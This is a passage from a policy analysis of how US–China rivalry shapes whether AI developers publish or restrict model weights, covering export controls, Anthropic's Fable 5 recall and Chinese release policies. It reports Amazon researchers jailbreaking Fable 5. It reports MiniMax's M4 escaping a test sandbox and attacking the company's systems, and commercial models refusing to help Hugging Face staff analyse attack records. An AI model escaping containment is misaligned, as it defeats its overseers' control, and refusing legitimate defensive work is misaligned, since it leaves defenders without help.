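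The weakness did not last long. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The following month, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. The delay was therefore roughly five months. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the simplest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

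Commey warns against treating such lags as the time a particular group has to wait. The Chinese government could wait less, because it may get an unpublished Chinese model, a stolen American one, or access to a closed service through a middleman. A small defender could wait much longer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, and few hospitals have that many. Equal test scores also don't guarantee that one model can replace another in practice.

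According to Commey's analysis, withholding a model does nothing to weaken a state that already has an adequate substitute, but it still deprives defenders of a tool. The remaining reasons to withhold it are to prevent misuse by others and to avoid the lasting harm of a release that nobody can reverse. In hacking, China appears to have adequate substitutes for American models about half a year old, but public tests don't show that it has an equal to the newest ones. Keeping models closed can therefore plausibly delay China for some months after each American advance, and the United States would have to keep advancing to preserve that benefit.

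### When restriction drives people elsewhere

A closed model can refuse to help defenders even when they have access to it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, whose staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commey recounts that they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also avoided sending the evidence to an outside company. One incident can't show how often such refusals happen, and a developer could reduce them by giving verified emergency teams special access without publishing any weights.

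In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that restricting open-weight models can reduce safety if nobody offers a supervised alternative. In most countries, companies and public bodies must either adapt a published model or send their data to a foreign service. If governments restrict the published models, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation, so regulators would see less of how people use AI.

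The evidence for this shift is indirect. Gomes cites an American investigation of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade controls on hardware, but not that they would respond the same way to a company keeping its weights private. Forbidden workplace tools include closed services such as ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't show people moving to models that nobody monitors. Even if a restriction pushes some users out of sight, it could still reduce total misuse.

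Commey makes a narrower claim than Gomes. In Commey's model, restriction sometimes does more good than harm, depending on who can find a substitute and how quickly. Gomes is more concerned with whether anyone can supervise the use that continues, and would allow wide distribution of weights while putting safeguards into the chips that run them. Some chips could, for example, keep a verifiable record of large training jobs. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that old chips without these features would remain a problem. The plan would also need both the United States and China to agree, since together they host nearly as many of the public cloud regions with AI chips as the rest of the world.

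## Has the United States closed its models because of China?

Rivalry with China has more clearly affected who may use the best American models than whether anyone can download them. The federal government has twice put export controls on AI models themselves rather than on the chips that train them, through a Biden administration rule in January 2025 and an order to Anthropic in June 2026. Officials cited foreign adversaries both times, but both measures applied to models whose developers had already decided to keep the weights private. Between the two measures, the government began encouraging American companies to publish more model weights, partly to compete with Chinese companies.

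### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a new control on model weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), explained that a developer would need permission to send a closed model's weights abroad if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule also extended to closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export controls.

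Whether a developer could send weights abroad depended on the recipient. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Britain, would face almost no restrictions. Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO, could receive weights from American and allied developers if the facility storing them met security standards. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places could not receive them. A company was classified by the home of its ultimate parent, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese.

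The rule sorts companies by nationality, which is one sign of rivalry, and it built on earlier chip controls aimed mainly at China. But officials also worried about other dangers. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), warned of military uses and mass surveillance by governments, and of people without expertise using AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

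The rule gave developers no reason to close a model. It exempted published weights, so a company could avoid the licensing requirement by posting its model's weights online. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Since the best open-weight models now come from China, a Chinese release might have let American companies export closed models of the same standard without a license.

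BIS used training compute to estimate a model's ability, but compute has become a poor measure of it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The original threshold would have missed these models. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, which would have made it miss even more.

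The control never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it put in the second tier. The administration was no friendlier to China than its predecessor. In the same announcement, BIS promised to keep American AI out of adversaries' hands and warned companies about letting anyone use American chips to train or run Chinese models.

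### Publishing models to compete with China

Chinese competition gave American companies a reason to publish their models' weights. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. In August OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private.

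The White House made support for open models federal policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, but left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes this as a shift for the United States. China's action plan also backs open models, and Daniels and Dohmen see both countries using such models to gain influence abroad. The Energy Department has since started a Genesis Open Models Initiative.

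In August 2026 the administration finished a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities before release. It has not published the details, but according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, insiders say the scheme covers only state-of-the-art closed models. The White House has not explained why it left out open ones. Tech Brew guesses that officials want American companies to build more open models to compete with China's. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, says the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source AI. There is also a practical explanation, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove the safeguards the government has tested.

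In these cases, rivalry seems to have pushed the United States towards openness, contrary to the usual claim. However, the American companies with the strongest models still keep the weights private.

### Anthropic's own limits on Mythos

Anthropic restricted its most capable model two months before the government did, limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it feared misuse. It gave them access through its Project Glasswing programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Glasswing has had foreign as well as American partners, so admission did not depend on nationality.

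On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both versions used the same underlying model, and Anthropic kept the weights of both private, so comparing them helps show why it restricted access. Anthropic decided how widely to release each version based on how much it would help with hacking. Chinese state hackers were no doubt among the people Anthropic worried about, but the limits on Mythos 5 also kept out American criminals.

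### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 was available for three days. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got past its safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

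Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access to it, "wherever located". Under American export law, sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The order therefore applied to a customer in London, a foreign engineer in Anthropic's offices and anyone in Beijing. Lutnick threatened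 criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it would obey, but that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would practically stop new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

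According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the American government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The Commerce Department regularly sends private "is informed" letters telling companies they need a licence for a particular transaction, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

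It may not have been lawful either. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how people use a hosted model. The department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority.

### Was China the reason?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He cited this risk in the order itself, which treated people differently by nationality. On its face, this is strong evidence that rivalry leads the United States to restrict access.

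But Lutnick offered no evidence for the risk. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked him on 18 June for the factual basis.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The claim depends on this one unnamed source, so it is not conclusive. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got access, or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that it already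 prohibited use of its products from China.

In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened".

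If that is right, the government first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or take it down for everyone, and banned foreigners from using it only when Anthropic refused. The ban was perhaps the quickest legal way to get the model withdrawn. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to such private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. China would still have mattered, because the department needed a foreign threat to justify an export control, and a model that helps hackers is more worrying when a powerful rival employs many of them. But the government could have wanted a jailbroken hacking tool off the market even without a Chinese rival.

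The jailbreak itself may have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders made similar criticisms. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the researchers had merely asked the kind of questions defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

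The result for Kimi K2.7 weakens Lutnick's stated reason for the order. If a Chinese model could do everything in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 from China's military would not have denied it those abilities. The members of Congress also asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things. Officials could defend the order by saying they feared what a better jailbreak would unlock, since only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic thought people would probably find broad jailbreaks eventually.

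Critics suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the dispute. An official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic's models because no others were as capable.

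The treatment of OpenAI later that month suggests that a grudge is not the whole explanation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Altman said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" rather than a phone call, although he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to. His stated reason for the order could reflect a fear of China, of criminals, or both.

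### How the government lifted the controls

The terms for the models' return had more to do with hacking than with nationality. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance of a model reaching someone the government wanted to exclude, and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

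In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. According to Sobhan, Lutnick said he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

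None of the three undertakings required Anthropic to check users' nationality. If the government's main objection had been to foreigners using Fable 5, the settlement would have done little to address it. Anthropic fixed the jailbreak and agreed to closer supervision. It also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to supply computing power for government testing and research.

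The episode gave Washington more influence over future releases. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if a company declined, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as a de facto licensing regime.

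The order affected access to models that were already closed, since Anthropic had not published the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government could get the models switched off within hours only because they were closed and Anthropic controlled the service. Foreign customers noticed this, and some European politicians called for AI that Washington could not turn off.

### Money, misuse and Chinese customers

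Companies had decided to keep their weights private years earlier, and mostly for other reasons. In June 2020, more than two years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a hosted service. It said at the time that it had not published the model because fees would help pay for its research, the largest models were difficult and expensive for most people to run, and a hosted service made it easier to respond to misuse. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld even the model's size from the technical report, citing safety and competition, and its closest competitors then were American.

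Meta is a useful test of the commercial explanation because for years it published its best models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that this did not undercut Meta's revenue because its business, unlike OpenAI's, was not selling access to models. By July 2025 he was less sure, telling investors that some models were becoming too large for many outsiders to use and wondering whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private when it released the model in April 2026. Zuckerberg's worry about helping competitors would make sense even if all of them were American.

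Revenue doesn't explain why American companies turn away paying Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking access to its developer service from China in July 2024. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it does not serve. It said that Beijing could force such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance China's military or to train rival models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

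This is better evidence of rivalry than the June order, because Anthropic acted by choice, gave China as a reason at the time and expected to lose money. Its motive was partly commercial, since preventing distillation also protects its business. But if it had worried only about criminals, it would have had no reason to sort customers by who owned them. However, Anthropic was deciding who could use a service that was already closed. Without a rival in China, it might well have accepted the customers it excluded and still kept its weights private, because publishing them would also have given the model to OpenAI, Google and any criminal who wanted it.

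## Why did Chinese companies release open models, and are they now holding them back?

China is the main exception to the claim that rivalry leads companies to close their models. Some researchers think American pressure even pushed Chinese developers towards openness. In 2026, however, the Chinese government began drafting export controls on AI, and companies including DeepSeek and MiniMax attached conditions to the release of their strongest models.

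### Did American controls make China more open?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that Chinese developers responded by turning to open models. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of American and Chinese model releases, scientific papers, US patents, and records from GitHub, the main website where programmers share code.

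Their central test uses "forks". A programmer who wants to adapt a project on GitHub usually starts by making a copy of it, called a fork, in a personal account. Jin and colleagues counted forks of projects related to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, in the weeks before and after four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States
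- the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, on 7 October 2022
- an expansion of those controls on 17 October 2023
- a further tightening on 2 December 2024

They used the week before each event as the baseline. They also tracked projects unrelated to LLMs, in case all activity on GitHub was changing at once.

Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of LLM projects rose by 14.3 per 100 projects among developers associated with China and by 1.2 per 100 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

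Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls made open models more valuable in China because no foreign supplier could withdraw them and engineers could compress them to run on weaker chips. Huawei did something similar with phones, developing the open operating system OpenHarmony after it lost access to parts of Google's Android ecosystem.

After October 2022, Chinese researchers also published more, relative to Americans, on making AI cheaper to train and run. But Jin and colleagues compared the number of these papers, not their share of each country's output, so some of the increase may just reflect the growth of Chinese AI research.

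A more serious weakness of the fork figures is that the researchers had to guess each developer's country from the hour of the day. They assigned copies made between midnight and 17:59 to China and copies made from 18:00 onwards to the United States, so the Chinese period is three times as long. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study did too, the Chinese group includes anyone who copied a project during the European working day or the morning in New York, and a worldwide surge of interest in LLMs would look mostly Chinese. The longer period alone would not produce a twelvefold difference, but the method does not cleanly separate Chinese developers from American ones.

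Other events could also have caused some of the copying. For example, DeepSeek published its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, and many developers would have wanted to try it even without the controls.

Even a perfect count of forks wouldn't explain why companies released open models, because it would measure only what developers wanted to use. A programmer in Shanghai who copied Meta's Llama after a new chip rule would add to the Chinese total even if no Chinese company had released anything. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively, and that Chinese companies released many more open models after 2022. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off a rush to build LLMs in many countries, so Chinese releases would probably have increased even without the chip controls. Jin and colleagues call the link an association, and their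 evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Chips, customers and reputation

Chinese companies had several other reasons to publish, one of which also stems from the chip controls. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, covers most of them in his August 2026 essay, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Webster (2026) explains that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the company can use more of its chips for training.

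Chinese developers are short of computing power. When MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, announced its M4 model in December 2026, it wrote that "persistent compute constraints" made very large models especially hard to train. Its engineers had redesigned the model to run well on Chinese chips such as Huawei's and to need less high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is scarce in China. American export controls contribute to these shortages. If the shortages encouraged companies to publish their models, the rivalry made China more open in a way that can't be measured by counting forks.

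Publishing also attracts attention. Webster thinks the response to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed other start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and staff. Open models can also bring in money indirectly, since people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might then buy its cloud-computing services. Cheap open models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, which Chinese leaders may welcome after years of chip controls.

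Outsiders may improve a published model for free. Jin and colleagues examined test scores for 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models, of which 189 were official releases and the rest were other people's adaptations. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The scores run only to March 2025, and a developer can tune a model to do well on a public test without making it much more useful. A company with a small staff could still reasonably hope to learn something from hundreds of free variants.

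A trailing company gives up less by releasing its models openly than the leader would. When DeepSeek published R1, it had far fewer foreign customers to lose than OpenAI did. The race model in Mladenovic et al. also predicts that followers, rather than leaders, will open their models. If this explains why Chinese companies released open models, they are likely to become more secretive as they catch up.

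Openness has brought Chinese models to the attention of American researchers. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint site arXiv and found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also mention them, with only a modest preference for American models. A mention does not prove that anyone built on the model, since a paper might only test or criticise it.

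US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution discourage companies from naming Chinese models. If so, patents understate how much American businesses use them. Delay may also explain part of the gap, because the patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, and Chinese models were not widely known in the United States until R1.

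### Has Beijing made up its mind?

The Chinese government encouraged open source long before the American chip controls. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy called for open and collaborative innovation, and its 2017 national AI plan contained the phrase "open source and openness", five years before ChatGPT. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 supported open-source communities, and a 2025 AI policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". The controls cannot have created this policy, though they may have strengthened it. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese planners connect open source with technological self-reliance, industrial growth and influence over technical standards.

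On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some people took the speech to mean that China had committed itself to open-weight models whatever the risk, which Webster thinks is a misreading. A Chinese regulation on generative AI also requires equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

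Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster presumes it did not find the risks unacceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because people in China have to verify their identity online, the state monitors the platforms that reach large audiences, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster finds it more plausible that hacking against Chinese targets would trigger a crackdown.

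When Webster wrote, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was much closer, but Moonshot still published the weights in November. Either officials will tolerate more risk than they had faced in August, or they had not yet updated their rules for more capable models.

Some researchers expect that tolerance to end. Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models become nearly as risky as Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release. Chinese developers have argued publicly against restriction. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), maintained that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

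### Signs of tighter control

Tang had reason to speak up. Nine days before Xi's speech, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), drew on unnamed sources to describe a month of meetings between officials and leading AI companies. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said they also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

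Two sources added that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against China. This fear is not a direct reason to close Chinese models, since keeping them private does nothing to stop an American one. But closing them might prevent Americans from studying Chinese methods or finding weaknesses in models that Chinese ministries and companies use.

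Beijing was also trying to keep AI companies and experts in China. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. According to Reuters' sources, officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws. In June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data. The Straits Times carried a report that China had extended travel restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies.

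These measures are better evidence of rivalry with the US than of a move away from open models. The Chinese government can stop a foreign company from buying a start-up, or a researcher from travelling, and still let Chinese developers publish every model they make. It may even prefer this, because open models spread Chinese technology abroad while the people who can build the next ones stay in China.

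At a round table in May, Chinese legal experts proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while those with more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly, or could circulate only within China. The proposal is not government policy, but an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it, which suggests that people close to the state are taking the idea seriously.

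### The draft export controls

China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry published proposals on 16 October to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, and in the meantime companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers selling technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting a foreign entity take control of its owner, which would describe the Manus deal.

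Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, described some details of the rules, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The account gave three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The rules would also restrict models of any size trained on "important data", and ban the export of those trained on "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security. The ban would also cover AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

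These proposals are much gentler on open models than the July talks might have suggested. Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *The commerce ministry explains its revised export catalogue*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that companies open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they declared the export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, as would selling access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface. Less than a week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source and license their technology overseas.

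China's proposal differs from the American measures in what it restricts. The Biden administration's rule, which used the same 10^26 threshold, exempted all published weights, while the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to a hosted service. China would leave hosted services unrestricted but require developers of restricted models to tell the government before publishing the weights. Even if officials granted every licence, they would know about each release in advance and have a legal procedure for refusing a licence later.

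The ministry gave safety as a main reason. It proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restricting AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. It said terrorists or other hostile groups could use such tools to attack important computer systems. A spokesperson said the revision was routine and did not target any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, described the proposals as part of China's competition with Washington.

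Both accounts could be right. A ban on exporting malware generators makes sense with or without an American rival, but controls on chip design and on the links between computers in large data centres have more to do with protecting an industry. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to found in July, so the rules would favour those countries. The effect on open models depends largely on how officials apply the malware ban to general-purpose models that can also write malware.

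### What DeepSeek and MiniMax have said

People have announced the end of Chinese openness too early before. When MiniMax launched its M2.7 model only as a hosted service, ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* warned that businesses used to running the company's models themselves would now depend on computers in China. But MiniMax had only delayed releasing the weights, which it published in April 2026. According to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026), the company hoped to work with hardware and software partners around the world, and Huawei and Nvidia were among the companies supporting the model on its first day.

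DeepSeek's new rules could cause delays too, although the company has kept its commitment to open weights. On 3 December it published a summary of its policy on "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could harm society on a large scale. TMTPost's *DeepSeek publishes its policy on systemic AI risks* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a growing body of research suggested the most advanced models might already be capable of such harm, and that DeepSeek wanted a systematic way to identify, measure and reduce it. The company named four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

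Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek publishes an AI risk management policy*, describes how the company will apply the policy. It tests any model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its hosted service. It then compares the model with others in each area of risk and assigns it to one of three levels:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the applicable safety tests.
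- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, put safeguards in place and obtain approval.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its limits.

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of any weights at L2 or above. Its members come from the company's own teams, including management, safety and product development, and it can invite outside experts.

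DeepSeek's stated reasons all concern safety. The company does not propose to withhold models from Americans, and it argues that open weights help research, the economy and society's defences. Liu points out that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

However, the levels depend on what competitors publish. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it surpassed earlier open-weight models at hacking, which raised the level at which DeepSeek's stricter rules begin. This fits Commey's point about substitutes, but if every company reasoned this way, one careless release would loosen the rules for all of them.

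MiniMax's treatment of M4 is harder to interpret. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company removed some capabilities from the general release and will offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. During testing, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had survived expert review and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It also escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them.

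These results give MiniMax an obvious safety reason for caution, and Ma presents the restriction as balancing innovation with security. Ma reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new limits to prevent misuse. Liu Wei, an AI researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that companies were setting stricter conditions for releasing frontier models but had not abandoned open source. The Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible, but Z.ai's two-week delay over GLM-5.3 also supports the safety explanation.

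Safety doesn't fully explain why the approved institutions must be Chinese. A university in Singapore could use M4 to repair software as responsibly as one in Shanghai, and Anthropic let foreign partners use Mythos Preview to do so. MiniMax may simply find it easier to check Chinese institutions and hold them to their promises. It may also be anticipating the proposed export controls, which would restrict AI that finds vulnerabilities. M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, is also over the threshold for large models. In that case MiniMax would be acting to obey the law, and the government's motive would matter more. Fear of misuse will look like the better explanation if MiniMax admits foreign institutions once developers have repaired the flaws, and rivalry will look like the better one if it still keeps them out.

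## If the contest is zero-sum, can cooperation still make sense?

In a strictly zero-sum contest, no deal can help both sides, because one side can gain only if the other loses. Two chess players can't both improve their chances of winning by agreeing on the next move. If American and Chinese interests in AI conflicted this way on every issue, the two governments would have nothing to negotiate about.

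Parts of the US–China contest are close to zero-sum. If an Indonesian ministry hires Alibaba to run its AI services, an American company loses the contract, and a lead in military AI is valuable mainly because the other side lacks it. But if criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals in both the US and China, neither country would gain from the other's losses. Game theorists call a contest "mixed-motive" when the players have both shared and conflicting interests. Most contests between states are like this, and even countries at war usually share an interest in avoiding mutual destruction.

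### How much a rival's gain matters

Rivalry can still wreck a deal that would leave both countries better off. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the reason into a formula. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, started from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to ask whether a partner will later use its share of the gains as a weapon. A state therefore values a deal at

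U = V − k(W − V)

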